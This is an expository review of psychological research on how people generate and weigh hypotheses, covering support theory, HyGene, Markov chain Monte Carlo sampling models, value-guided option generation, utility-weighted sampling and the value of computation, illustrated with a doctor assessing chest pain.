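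Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories before judging them. This doesn't always make judgements more accurate. It did in the experiments on students' majors, where people gave too little probability to the catch-all. But all four Tel Aviv averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so drawing attention to a possibility can also make people overrate it. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about a nuclear waste site by going through every unlikely way radioactivity could escape. The audience may leave more worried, because they hadn't realised how many things could go wrong.

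### How memory might produce the list

Support theory starts from the descriptions a person is comparing and doesn't explain how a hypothesis comes to mind. In *Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment*, Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues (2008) offer a model of how this happens, called HyGene (short for "hypothesis generation").

Suppose a doctor meets a patient with chest pain. In the model, the symptoms act as cues that activate her memories of past patients, and the more a past patient resembles this one, the more active that memory becomes. The most active memories combine into a rough picture of the typical similar case. She then compares this picture with the diseases she knows, and those that match it best are the most likely to come to mind.

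Hypotheses come to mind one at a time. Each joins a set of leading contenders if it is active enough in memory to compete with those already there. The idea of such a set goes back to Gettys and Fisher. Its size is limited by working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. The search ends when several attempts in a row fail to find a hypothesis good enough to add. A doctor, for example, then judges how probable a disease is by comparing its support in memory with the total support for all the diseases she has in mind. She also uses these few diseases to choose her next questions.

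Suppose five diseases have 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 units of support. A doctor who could hold all five in mind would give the best-supported disease a probability of 40%. If she holds only the top three, she will give it 40/80, or 50%, and if she holds only the top two, 40/65, or about 62%. The model therefore predicts that people who are distracted, or who have less working memory, will be more confident in the hypotheses they do consider.

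It also predicts subadditivity. If someone asks the doctor about each of the five diseases separately, and each time she compares that disease with the two best-supported others, her answers will be 50%, 31%, 19%, 16% and 11%, which sum to 127%.

Thomas and colleagues used three sets of computer simulations to show that the model reproduces several known findings, including how errors in generating hypotheses lead to errors in judging them. This is weaker support than predicting a new finding would be, because the known findings could have guided the model's design. The Tel Aviv result is also hard to explain by limited memory, since four survival times are not many to keep in mind.

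The model is worse at explaining how people think of hypotheses that are not stored in memory. A doctor who has never seen or read about a patient with both a torn aorta and a particular lung infection has no memory of the pair for the symptoms to activate. Every doctor lacks memories of most of the trillion possible combinations of forty diseases. People sometimes think of a combination they have never met, so they must be able to construct hypotheses as well as remember them. Dasgupta and colleagues propose that people generate hypotheses by random sampling. Their proposal is meant to explain both the unpacking effect and its opposite, superadditivity, in which naming untypical members of a category makes the category seem less probable.

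## Do people draw their hypotheses as random samples?

A random sample of hypotheses can replace a list of their probabilities. Suppose the doctor could draw explanations for her patient's chest pain at random, each with a chance equal to its posterior probability. Out of 100 draws, about 70 would be indigestion, about 28 a strained muscle and about two a tear in the aorta, so she could estimate the probabilities by counting. With only ten draws, her estimates would be rough, and she would have an 82% chance of never drawing the tear.

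Dasgupta and colleagues think that people generate hypotheses roughly by sampling at random from the posterior, and that many of their errors come from stopping after a small sample. But people can't sample from the posterior directly, because they would need to know the probabilities they are trying to estimate. The model therefore uses a method that only has to compare two hypotheses at a time.

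### How the search works

Statisticians call the method Markov chain Monte Carlo. "Monte Carlo" refers to estimating something by random sampling, and a Markov chain is a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before. If h is the current hypothesis, h′ a proposed one and d the evidence, the search goes like this:

1. Start at a hypothesis that the question names. If it names none, draw one from the prior.
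2. Propose another hypothesis, usually one similar to the current one.
3. Move to it with probability min(1, P(h′ | d) / P(h | d)). Otherwise stay, and count another visit to the current hypothesis.
4. Repeat until there have been N visits. The judged probability of a hypothesis is its share of the visits.

A more probable hypothesis always wins acceptance, and a less probable one sometimes does. The comparison in step 3 doesn't need the sum in Bayes' rule, so the search can begin before anyone has looked at the whole hypothesis space. If it runs for long enough, each hypothesis's share of the visits approaches its posterior probability. (This requires that the proposals can eventually reach every hypothesis, and are as likely to lead from h to h′ as from h′ to h.)

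In Dasgupta and colleagues' toy network of eight diseases, each disease has a prior and a chance of causing each symptom. Food poisoning, for example, has a prior of 20%, and it causes fever in 20% of cases, nausea in 70% and fatigue in 40%. Stomach cancer has a prior of 5% and never causes fever, so a patient with stomach cancer has a fever only by coincidence. Take a patient with all three symptoms and suppose, to keep the example small, that he has exactly one of the eight diseases. The network's numbers then give these posteriors:

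| Disease | Part of the body | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Food poisoning | Gut | 67.7% |
| Cold | Chest | 11.7% |
| Respiratory flu | Chest | 11.1% |
| Stomach flu | Gut | 9.2% |
| Gastroenteritis | Gut | 0.28% |
| Stomach cancer | Gut | 0.016% |
| Tuberculosis or lung cancer | Chest | Less than 0.01% |

The probability of a gut disease is therefore 77%. Now suppose someone asks how likely it is that the patient has "stomach cancer or any other gut disease". The search starts at stomach cancer, and might continue as follows:

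| Visit | Proposal | Chance of acceptance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | Stomach cancer |
| 2 | Gastroenteritis, 18 times as probable | 100% | Gastroenteritis |
| 3 | Cold, 42 times as probable | 100% | Cold |
| 4 | Stomach flu, 0.79 times as probable | 79% | Rejected, so cold again |
| 5 | Food poisoning, 5.8 times as probable | 100% | Food poisoning |
| 6 | Respiratory flu, 0.16 times as probable | 16% | Rejected, so food poisoning again |

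Four of the six visits were to gut diseases, so a person who stopped here would answer 67%. Another run could give a very different answer.

### How the starting point changes the answer

The errors of a short search are partly systematic, because they depend on where it starts. Suppose each step in the example proposes one of the other seven diseases at random, and the search stops after four visits. If the question mentions food poisoning, the search starts there, and the average answer over many runs is 94%. The average is 82% if the search starts at a gut disease drawn from the prior, and 72% if it starts at stomach cancer.

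Food poisoning is so much more probable than the alternatives that a search starting there rejects most proposals and rarely leaves. A search that starts at stomach cancer accepts almost any proposal. It often moves to a cold or respiratory flu, and may then need several visits to return to a gut disease. After 100 visits, the starting point barely matters, and all three averages are within about a percentage point of 77%.

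The model therefore predicts both effects of unpacking a category: typical examples raise its judged probability, and untypical ones lower it. The lowering effect, called superadditivity, is a problem for HyGene and similar memory models, in which mentioning a member of the category can only raise the category's judged probability.

Dasgupta and colleagues explain three other findings in the same way. In the weak evidence effect, a little evidence for an unlikely cause makes people think the outcome is less probable. If the patient's grandmother had stomach cancer, for example, a gut disease should be very slightly more likely, which they represent by raising the prior of stomach cancer from 5% to 6%. But the evidence also makes the search start at stomach cancer, and this lowers the estimated probability of a gut disease by more than the higher prior raises it.

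In the dud alternative effect, people think a possibility more likely after hearing implausible alternatives to it. If the question is whether the patient has a chest disease "as opposed to stomach cancer or any other gut disease", the search again starts at stomach cancer and soon moves away from gut diseases. In the example, the average estimate for a chest disease would be 28%, although the correct probability is 23%. The estimate would be 18% if the question mentioned only "a gut disease" as the alternative and the search started at a gut disease drawn from the prior.

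Some experiments found a self-generation effect, in which people give a set of hypotheses a lower probability if they thought of it themselves than if someone else supplied it. In the model, a person who searches for the two most likely chest diseases considers several alternatives along the way, which lowers the probability they give to those two. Someone who receives the same pair starts at a good hypothesis and tends to stay there. The experiments on university majors found the reverse, so this explanation must be incomplete.

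All these predictions depend on step 1. Dasgupta and colleagues specify that a search with no named hypothesis starts at a hypothesis drawn from the prior, but their explanation of superadditivity assumes that this hypothesis is in the category. If an unprompted search in the small example could start at any of the eight diseases, its average answer after four visits would be 61%. Naming stomach cancer would then raise the judged probability of a gut disease to 72% instead of lowering it.

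### Experiments with hidden objects

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the two unpacking effects with everyday scenes, because people know them well and the researchers could calculate the right answers. Participants learned that a scene contained a table, for example, and estimated the probability that it also contained an object beginning with C. Some questions gave typical examples ("a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object beginning with C"), some gave untypical ones (a cannon, a cow, a canoe), and some gave none. The model's probabilities came from a collection of scenes with hand-labelled objects.

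In the first experiment, 59 people had 20 seconds for each question. Typical examples raised their estimates and atypical ones lowered them, as the model predicted.

The second experiment, with 180 people, tested whether the effect depended on the examples themselves or on how well they suited the scene. A crosswalk, for instance, is typical near a road but not near a sink, while a coffee maker is typical near a sink but not near a road. Untypical examples lowered estimates in both kinds of scene, but typical examples did not significantly raise them in either, so the experiment replicated only half of the first result. The model's predictions still correlated closely with the average answers (r = 0.96).

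A search that stops earlier should depend more on its starting point, so both effects should grow when people are hurried or distracted. The other two experiments tested this:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Raising effect of typical examples | Lowering effect of untypical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 62 | 5 seconds per question, with more pay for faster answers | Larger in fast answers than in slow ones | No significant difference |
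| Memory load | 69 | Three digits to remember during each question | No significant difference from the first experiment | Larger than in the first experiment |

Each kind of pressure strengthened only one effect, a different one in each case. Dasgupta and colleagues call this partial confirmation. They also write that superadditivity increases under time pressure, but they did not find this when they compared fast and slow answers.

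They fitted the model to each experiment by choosing the number of visits that best matched the answers. The best-fitting number fell from 230 in the first two experiments to 170 under time pressure and 110 under memory load. They also let the assumed number of hidden objects vary, and it fell from six to three and then to two. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much of the change came from shorter searches and how much from simpler hypotheses.

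The finding that mentioning typical examples raises probability judgments may not be robust. An earlier study by Steven Sloman and colleagues found the effect only when the category was vague, and only because of one question. People judged "guns that you buy at a hardware store" more likely when the question mentioned staple guns. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that their time limit revealed the effect by cutting the search short. But their second experiment used the same time limit and did not find the effect.

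### Building a hypothesis from an example

With eight diseases, step 2 of the search can take its proposals from a list, but many hypotheses are rules that a person has to put together from simpler ideas. One model of this uses a grammar, a set of instructions for combining concepts at random into complete rules, which the learner then checks against the evidence. Bramley, Rothe and colleagues (2018) object in *Grounding Compositional Hypothesis Generation in Specific Instances* that this wastes most of the learner's effort. About 20% of the rules from their own grammar are true of everything ("all cones are red or not red"), 15% contradict themselves, and many others conflict with what the learner has already seen.

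Their alternative, the Instance Driven Generator, starts from an example. Imagine a scene that follows a hidden rule and contains a small red cone, a medium green cone and a large green cone. The generator builds a hypothesis about the rule in four stages:

1. Pick a cone and one of its features, such as the medium cone's size.
2. Turn the feature into a condition, such as "medium or larger".
3. Perhaps extend the condition with another feature, such as "medium or larger, and green".
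4. Count how many cones meet the condition and choose a matching quantity, such as "at least two cones are medium or larger, and green".

The learner makes random choices at every stage, so this is still a kind of sampling. But every hypothesis it produces is true of at least one scene that follows the rule.

Bramley and colleagues compared the two methods in a task based on Zendo, a game in which players work out a secret rule about arrangements of pieces. Thirty people each tried to work out ten rules. For each rule, they saw one arrangement that followed it, built and tested seven of their own, and then judged which of eight new arrangements followed it. These judgments were right 66% of the time.

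When each method produced 10,000 rules, an average of 610 from the generator and 352 from the grammar fitted all eight scenes a participant had seen. The generator also predicted the new scenes more accurately when a learner was limited to 1, 10 or 100 hypotheses. With 10,000, the grammar was slightly more accurate, at 72% against 70%. Building from examples therefore seems most useful to learners who can consider the fewest hypotheses.

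The evidence that people draw their hypotheses as random samples is weaker. Overall, the generator matched participants' answers better than the grammar did, and it best described ten people, compared with three for the grammar. But random guessing best described the other seventeen. Participants may have misjudged whether some scenes fitted their rule, as Bramley and colleagues suggest, but they may also have used some other method.

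Age seems to affect how people construct rules. In *Active inductive inference in children and adults* (2023), 54 children of about nine and 50 adults investigated hidden rules by running their own tests. The children's guesses were more complex and more varied than the adults', but the children found simple rules less reliably. A learner whose guesses vary more is more likely to think of something unusual, but also spends more time on bad ideas.

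### What explaining does

The task a person is doing can also change which hypotheses come to mind. Brockbank and Walker (2022), in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, showed 86 students eight fishing lures, each made of two shapes, and told them which ones had caught fish. Half had to explain each result, and the others had to describe the lure. A lure caught fish if its bottom shape was pointed. Of the students who explained, 51.2% found this rule, compared with 18.6% of those who described.

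The explainers did better even though they mentioned fewer features, about 1.1 per lure compared with the describers' 3.8. The explainers' features were more often general, such as "pointed" rather than "triangle". The two groups remembered the lures about equally well, so greater attention probably doesn't explain the explainers' advantage.

Brockbank and Walker then showed the students a list of possible rules, with all the evidence in view, and asked how good each one was. Both groups rated the correct rule close to the top of the scale. The explainers rated it slightly higher according to one statistical test but not another. In a second experiment, with 164 students and a finer scale, the explainers gave the correct rule 81.1 out of 100 and the describers gave it 84.9, which was not a reliable difference. So most describers had failed to think of a rule they would have recognised as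 good.

This result fits the sampling model if explaining changes the proposals in step 2 but not the comparison in step 3. It does not show that explaining helps people find missing hypotheses in general, because the correct rule here was broad and matched what people know about fish hooks, and explaining seems to favour rules with those qualities. In some of the earlier studies that Brockbank and Walker review, explaining made learners overlook exceptions. The students could also see all the evidence, which made the hypotheses easy to evaluate, so explaining might still affect evaluation when it is harder.

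### Keeping a few hypotheses while evidence arrives

The search in the disease example uses a fixed set of evidence. A learner who keeps getting new evidence can instead use a particle filter, which tracks several hypotheses ("particles"), each with a weight. After each observation, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule, as if these hypotheses were the only ones. One or two hypotheses may soon have most of the weight. The learner can then copy the hypotheses with high weights, drop those with low weights and generate some new ones.

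In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a model of this kind to analyse how 100 children aged seven to ten tried to open five locked boxes with 13 keys. A teacher had told the children, wrongly, that each key opened the box of the same colour. In fact, the number on the key had to match the number of shapes on the box. Within the five minutes allowed, 66 children opened every box, but only 15 then applied the number rule to new boxes. The others had mostly found the right keys without finding the rule.

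The locks were stiff, so the right key sometimes failed. Suppose a child thinks the colour rule and the number rule equally likely, and expects a correct key to work 80% of the time. She tries the pink key on the pink box, and it does not open. This failure had a 20% chance under the colour rule and was certain under the number rule, so the probability of the colour rule falls from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or about 17%. A second failure lowers it to 4%. A child who thought the right key always worked would have dropped the colour rule after the first failure. Children often tried the same key again, which suggests they made some allowance for bad luck.

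Qin and colleagues tested versions of the model with and without this allowance for unreliable keys, and with and without a way to generate hypotheses that were not on the initial list. They scored each version on how well it reproduced the children's progress through the boxes, with lower scores indicating a closer match. The full model scored 45.9. The score rose to 100.2 without the allowance, 108.6 without new hypotheses, and 327.0 without either.

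When the models predicted which key a child would try next, the evidence for generating new hypotheses remained strong, but allowing for unreliable keys made no significant difference. The versions that could not generate new hypotheses always ended up with the correct rule because Qin and colleagues had put it on the initial list. This is a flaw, because including the correct rule from the start can make learning look much easier than it is.

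The study does not show how many hypotheses a child keeps in mind, because Qin and colleagues chose a small number in advance. They also ran simulations in which language models wrote the hypotheses as short computer programs. One model, GPT-5.2, could open all the boxes while keeping only one hypothesis and revising it as results came in. Qin and colleagues warn against treating these simulations as a model of children.

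### Why a good fit is not enough

Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that many versions of Markov chain Monte Carlo make indistinguishable predictions about psychological effects, and they do not insist that people follow their version in detail. They compare Markov chain Monte Carlo with importance sampling, in which a person draws hypotheses independently and weights each one to correct for how she drew it. Both methods predict that naming typical examples of a category raises its probability, but only Markov chain Monte Carlo predicts that naming atypical ones lowers it, because in importance sampling a poor hypothesis does not affect the next draw.

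Superadditivity is therefore evidence that considering one hypothesis affects which ones people consider next, but it is not strong evidence for this particular algorithm. Sloman and colleagues had explained it by saying that atypical examples distract people from typical ones, which could happen without anything like an acceptance rule.

There is even less evidence for the proposal rule. Of the seven effects that Dasgupta and colleagues simulate, only anchoring, in which an initial suggestion pulls later estimates towards it, requires proposals to be similar to the current hypothesis. When they fitted the model to their own experiments, they let it propose any combination of objects with equal probability, regardless of similarity. The experiments therefore do not show whether people move between similar hypotheses. In *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, Bramley, Zhao and colleagues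 argue that people must do so when they revise a whole picture of the world, by making small random changes to the picture they already have.

How people propose new hypotheses determines which ones a short search will miss. If a doctor first suspects a stomach disease and proposes hypotheses close to her current one, she will mostly miss diseases of the chest. If she builds hypotheses from past patients instead, she will miss conditions that look unlike anything she has seen.

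None of these rules explains where the basic concepts come from. The disease network already contains all eight diseases, and Bramley, Rothe and colleagues say that their generator doesn't solve the problem of identifying the relevant features. A physician who had never heard of an aortic tear could run either procedure for ever without reaching it. The acceptance rule also compares only probabilities, so if she did know about the tear, her search would in the long run spend 2% of its visits on it, whether it was deadly or harmless.

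## Do the stakes affect which possibilities come to mind?

A doctor with time to consider only a few hypotheses would do better if dangerous ones, such as a tear in the aorta, came to mind more readily than equally rare harmless ones.

Most of the evidence on this concerns actions, such as ordering a scan. The hypotheses in an expected-value calculation describe states of the world, such as a tear, which the doctor can't choose. A rule that works well for one may work badly for the other. It makes sense to think first of actions that usually turn out well, but a doctor who thinks first of diseases that turn out well will miss the tear.

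### Actions that have paid off before

People can judge an action by working out its consequences in the present situation, which takes time, or by relying on a general impression of how well it has turned out before, which psychologists call its cached value. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) propose that cached values bring a few actions to mind, and people then work out the consequences of only those. The researchers tested this idea in nine experiments with 3,972 people.

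In the first, people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, contained seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated each one for how much they liked it in general and how good it would be that night. The 185 people in the analysis gave these ratings:

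| What people rated | Above average | Below average |
|---|---|---|
| General liking for the foods that came to mind | 66% | 13% |
| Suitability of those foods that night | 49% | 33% |
| Suitability of the food they chose | 85% | 3% |

A third of the foods that came to mind were poor choices for someone with a sore mouth, but people almost never picked one. General liking affected which foods came to mind about three times as much as suitability did, but had no significant effect on the final choice.

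People may simply know more foods they like than foods they dislike, so Morris and colleagues also used a task with a fixed set of options. Participants learned that each month of the year was worth between 1 and 12 points. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, and were told that the points no longer mattered. Months with more points still came to mind more often, but the effect was small. In three experiments, the fitted odds of thinking of a month were 26% to 42% higher for a 12-point month than for a 1-point month. Among the months people thought of, the points did not significantly affect which one they chose.

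Like the high-value months, the very worst months came to mind somewhat more often than mediocre ones. When people lost points for the months instead of earning them, value had no significant effect on which months they thought of.

The habit is hard to suppress, however. Morris and colleagues asked some people which dinner they would most want and others which they would least want. The second group thought of foods they liked over six times as often as the first group thought of foods they disliked.

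Thinking of actions this way can still be efficient. Morris and colleagues simulated agents with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Calculating an action's present value took 1 unit, and performing an action took 25. An agent that examined every action could therefore act only once, while an agent that acted purely on habit could act 41 times but chose less well. When cached values were a good but imperfect guide to present values, or even a rather weak one, agents earned the most by examining only the two to twelve actions with the highest cached values.

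The saving depends on the past being some guide to the present. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2018), in *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*, simulated a similar agent and found that it did poorly when the past was no guide. A doctor could run into this problem even if her experience is accurate. Sending a patient with chest pain home nearly always turns out well, so it will have a high cached value. A scan usually finds nothing, so it will have a lower one. If she generates actions from these values, a scan may not come to mind for the rare patient who needs it.

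### Likely and good

The idea extends beyond decisions. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research on planning, causal reasoning and moral judgment and concluded that the actions people consider by default are likely to occur and generally valuable. They suggest that people have this bias in so many tasks because it helps them make decisions.

In their earlier experiment, people learned how many points each of 14 words was worth, then answered questions for which the points were irrelevant, such as which word had the most vertical lines in its letters. In the best-fitting model, the old points carried an average of 17% of the weight in determining which words people considered, and they had little influence on about half of the 205 participants.

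*What Comes to Mind?* (Bear, Bensinger and colleagues, 2018) examines how likelihood and goodness together affect which possibilities people think of. The researchers began by asking people for the first number that came to mind for 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person could watch in a day. For 26 of the 40, the average answer fell between the amounts other people considered average and ideal.

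A second experiment controlled both factors. Four hundred people read about an invented hobby called "flubbing" and saw how many minutes each of 100 people had spent on it in the past week, with a health grade for each amount. For some participants, more flubbing was healthier, and for others it was dangerous beyond a few minutes. The first number of minutes that came to mind averaged 60 in the first group and 34 in the second. Their estimates of the average amount were much closer, at 49 and 41, so the health grades changed what came to mind more than what people believed to be common.

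Bear and colleagues could explain these answers best by multiplying how common an amount was by how good it was. Adding the two fitted worse, even with two extra adjustable parameters. Under multiplication, an amount needs both qualities: if it is common but very bad, or very good but almost unheard of, it will seldom come to mind. (*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports that the answers of language models also shift from what is likely towards an ideal.)

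The experiment doesn't show that people think of diagnoses the way they think of how long to spend on a hobby. People can choose how long to spend on a hobby, and nobody in the study was looking for a possible danger. If people did think of diagnoses that way, the doctor would hardly ever think of a tear, since it is both improbable and terrible.

Bad things do come to mind in some categories. Most people asked to think of a crime would probably think of murder before jaywalking. In *What comes to mind?*, Mills and Phillips (2022) use this example to argue that value is only one of the features that guide what people think of, and that the important features differ between categories.

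Mills and Phillips asked people to list members of seven categories, including zoo animals, jobs and vegetables, and had others rate how well various features described each one. Striking, large and dangerous animals came to mind most. They then measured how easily people could list members with a given feature, which they took as a sign of how relevant that feature was to the category. The more relevant the feature, the better it predicted what came to mind. The correlation was 0.61 overall, though it ranged from 0.28 for jobs to 0.91 for chain restaurants.

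The later journal article, *Locating what comes to mind in empirically derived representational spaces* (2023), also asked participants to make a choice. According to Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023), they imagined taking children who feared large animals to the zoo, with time to see only one animal. Large, dangerous animals still came to mind first, but people chose something cuter. As with the dinners, people fitted their choice to the situation, while their first ideas followed a general habit, in this case of thinking of dangerous animals.

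This makes it harder to predict which causes of chest pain a doctor will think of. Mills and Phillips suggest that a feature becomes relevant because knowing about it has been useful in the past. If so, a doctor who has learned to sort the causes by how quickly they kill may think of an aortic tear sooner than one who sorts them by organ.

### Drawing outcomes by what is at stake

If a doctor considered only ten possibilities drawn at random, she would usually miss a tear and would almost never think of a much rarer disaster. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, calculate that a person would need almost 700,000 random draws to have an even chance of including a one-in-a-million disaster, such as a fatal crash on a motorcycle ride without a helmet.

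Importance sampling can avoid this problem by drawing the important outcomes more often than their probabilities warrant, then giving each of those draws less weight. Suppose outcome o has probability p(o) and value u(o), and the agent draws it with probability q(o). Each draw gets the weight w(o) = p(o)/q(o), and the estimated expected value is

Σ w(o) × u(o) / Σ w(o)

where both sums run over the draws. The method works with many choices of q. Lieder and colleagues propose one they call utility-weighted sampling, in which

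q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

and ū is the average value of the action. An outcome therefore gets more draws if it is more probable or if its value is further from the average, in either direction. For a large number of draws, this choice makes the estimate vary as little as possible from one set of draws to the next.

In the original chest-pain example, sending the man home was worth 0 if the cause was harmless and −1,000 if he had a tear, so its expected value was −20. Utility-weighted sampling would treat the two possibilities like this:

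| Cause | Probability | Distance from −20 | Probability × distance | Share of draws | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98% | 20 | 19.6 | 50% | 1.96 |
| Tear | 2% | 980 | 19.6 | 50% | 0.04 |

The doctor now thinks of a tear in half of her draws. If five out of ten draws are tears, those five have a total weight of 0.2 and the other five have a total weight of 9.8. Her estimate is then 0.2 × (−1,000)/10 = −20, which is exactly right. With four tears it would be about −13, and with six about −30.

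Testing is worth −10, so she makes the right choice whenever she draws at least four tears, which happens 83% of the time. If she drew at random, she would order the test only when she drew a tear, which would happen 18% of the time.

Lieder and colleagues also give a version for choosing between two actions. It draws each possibility in proportion to its probability times the difference between the actions' values. The difference is 10 points if the cause is harmless and 990 if the man has a tear, so the doctor would draw the tear about two thirds of the time. She could then choose without the weights, by counting how often each action came out better and picking the winner. If she settled ties with a coin toss, she would pick the test 86% of the time after ten draws.

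This second version is better suited to making decisions because it favours the hypotheses most able to reverse a choice. She would never draw the hypothesis of an incurable disease that made both actions equally bad, however probable it was.

The first version is circular, because the formula for q contains the average the doctor is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people substitute the average value of similar past decisions. People would still seem to need to know how extreme an outcome is before they think of it, so Lieder and colleagues propose that the weighting happens earlier, when people form memories. In their model, an experience leaves a stronger memory the further its value is from what the person was used to, and stronger memories come to mind more often. A gambler who has lost $1 1,345 times and won $1,000 once might then be about as likely to think of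 the win as of a loss.

### What people remember

If this is right, people should overestimate how often extreme events happen. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. Excluding those who failed attention checks left 78 people. The more extreme an event, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency (a rank correlation of 0.46). They overestimated murders by a factor of 159 and fatal accidents by a factor of 35, but slightly underestimated headaches.

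However, the most extreme events were also among the rarest, and people may overestimate rare events for other reasons. For example, someone who has no idea how many murders there are may guess a middling number.

Christopher Madan and his colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which people repeatedly chose between doors that gave or took points. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave 40 or nothing with equal probability. A second pair worked the same way but took points instead. People were more likely to remember the 40-point wins and losses first than the equally common zeros, and they overestimated how often these extremes had happened.

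Their choices fitted their memories. They took the gamble on 45% of trials with gains and 35% of trials with losses. People who read descriptions of gambles usually gamble more on losses than on gains. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* also reports that this pattern reverses when people learn the outcomes from experience.

Madan and colleagues then added 40 points to every outcome, so that nobody could lose points. Zero, an unremarkable result in the first experiment, was now the worst possible one. People chose a gamble that paid 40 or zero over a certain 20 on only 14% of trials. So what counts as extreme seems to depend on what else a person has experienced, as the model assumes.

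Utility-weighted sampling also predicts choices between gambles that people only read about. Across 60 of these problems, its predictions correlated at 0.88 with how often people took the riskier option. The best competing models reached 0.92, but researchers had designed most of them to fit known patterns of choice, whereas Lieder and colleagues derived theirs from an argument about what would be efficient.

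### When extreme outcomes get too much attention

The correction in importance sampling works badly when there are very few draws. With one draw, it has no effect, because the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The doctor would value sending the man home at either 0 or −1,000, depending on what she drew, and her estimate would average −500 instead of −20. With ten draws, it would average about −26.

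The doctor's exaggerated fear did no harm in the original example because the man needed the test anyway. Suppose instead that his probability of a tear is 0.5%, so that sending him home has an expected value of −5 and is the better choice. Utility-weighted sampling still devotes half of the draws to the tear. After ten draws, the doctor would order an unnecessary test 17% of the time, compared with 5% if she had drawn at random. This may be acceptable, since each unnecessary test loses 5 points and each mistaken discharge in the original example loses 10. But a hospital could end up scanning far too many patients if most of them have a very low risk.

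High stakes can also make good outcomes come to mind more often. Lieder and colleagues simulated people deciding whether to buy a $2 lottery ticket with an expected value of about $1. The simulated people bought it almost half the time because the jackpot came to mind so often.

Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, argue that the sampling rule itself should change when time is short. Lieder and colleagues chose theirs to keep estimates from varying, which is the main concern when there are many draws, but with only a few, bias matters too. Nobandegani and colleagues therefore multiply each outcome's chance of being drawn by

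√(1 + 1/(d√s))

where d is the distance of its value from the average and s is the number of draws. This gives ordinary outcomes more attention when s is small, and makes almost no difference when s is large.

A difficulty with this rule is that d depends on the units of value, even though the units make no difference to an expected-value choice. With two draws and the values in the table, the tear would still get just under half of the draws. If the doctor measured the same values in thousands, so that a missed tear was worth −1 instead of −1,000, the tear's share would fall to 18%. The rule therefore can't determine how often to think about a disaster without some natural scale for value.

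People can also give extreme outcomes too little weight. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* describes an experiment in which people learned about gambles from experience. They gave extra weight to extreme outcomes, but they also chose as if rare outcomes happened less often than they did, and the second effect was considerably larger. They therefore tended to underweight outcomes that were both rare and extreme, though less than they underweighted outcomes that were only rare.

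This seems to conflict with the finding that people greatly overestimate how common murders are. The results may differ because people hear about murders from the news, while participants in the gambling experiment knew only about the outcomes they had seen. A stronger memory can make up for an event's rarity only if the person has some memory of the event. At the rate given earlier, one case of acute aortic syndrome per 980 patients with chest pain, a doctor who has seen 1,000 such patients has a 36% chance of never having seen a case.

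## When is it worth looking for another hypothesis?

A doctor who has never seen a torn aorta may still think of one if she keeps looking for explanations, asks a colleague or opens a textbook. But all of these take time, which a patient with a tear may not have. The standard rule is that an agent should keep thinking as long as the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the downsides of thinking longer.

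### The value of a minute's thought

Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, turned this rule into a formula for a computer program that worked on urgent medical decisions. For a choice between actions, the expected value of a computation c comes to

EVC(c) = Σ P(r) × V(best action given r) − V(best action now) − cost(c)

where the sum runs over the possible results r of the computation.

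Suppose the doctor has not yet worked out how well her patient's symptoms fit a tear. She thinks there is a 10% chance that a minute's thought will lead her to give a tear a probability of 10%, and a 90% chance that it will lead her to rule one out. For now, she gives it the average of the two, which is 1%. On the earlier scale from 0 to 100, her options have these values:

| Her view of a tear | Chance of reaching it | Value of sending him home | Value of testing |
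|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, without further thought | – | 99 | 98.91 |
| 10%, after a minute | 10% | 90 | 98.1 |
| Ruled out, after a minute | 90% | 100 | 99 |

If she acts now, she will send the man home, which is worth 99 points. If she thinks for a minute first and then picks the better action, she can expect 0.1 × 98.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 99.81 points. The minute is worth taking if the delay loses her less than 0.81 points. The whole gain comes from the one case in ten in which thinking changes her choice. If she would send him home whatever she concluded, the minute would be worth nothing, even if she learned a lot about his aorta.

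Thinking usually brings diminishing returns. In one of Horvitz's examples, the value of a decision rises quickly at first and then levels off, while each minute of delay subtracts the same amount. The best time to stop is when another moment's thought would add only as much value as the delay subtracts. If t minutes of thought make a decision worth 100 × (1 − e^(−t/2)) points and each minute of delay subtracts 5 points, the best time to stop is after 4.6 minutes. If each minute subtracts 10 points, it is after 3.2 minutes.

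A single computation may be useless on its own but valuable as the start of a longer series. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald allowed for this by assuming that the agent performs the computation and then continues in the best possible way. In the version given by *Learning to select computations* (2017), the value of the computation is the expected improvement from doing this, minus a penalty for the whole series. This value is usually too hard to calculate. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes a common shortcut, which is to assume that the agent will act immediately after the next computation.

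Psychologists apply the same trade-off to whole ways of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, suggest that we can explain much of human thought as the best use of limited time and mental resources. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, write the resource-rationality of a strategy h, for a given brain and environment, as

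RR(h) = E[u(result)] − E[cost]

where u(result) is the value of what the strategy leads to and the cost covers the time and mental resources it uses. A strategy is resource-rational if no other strategy the person could carry out has a higher average score. A doctor's habit of considering only three diagnoses might therefore be resource-rational even if it sometimes misses the right one.

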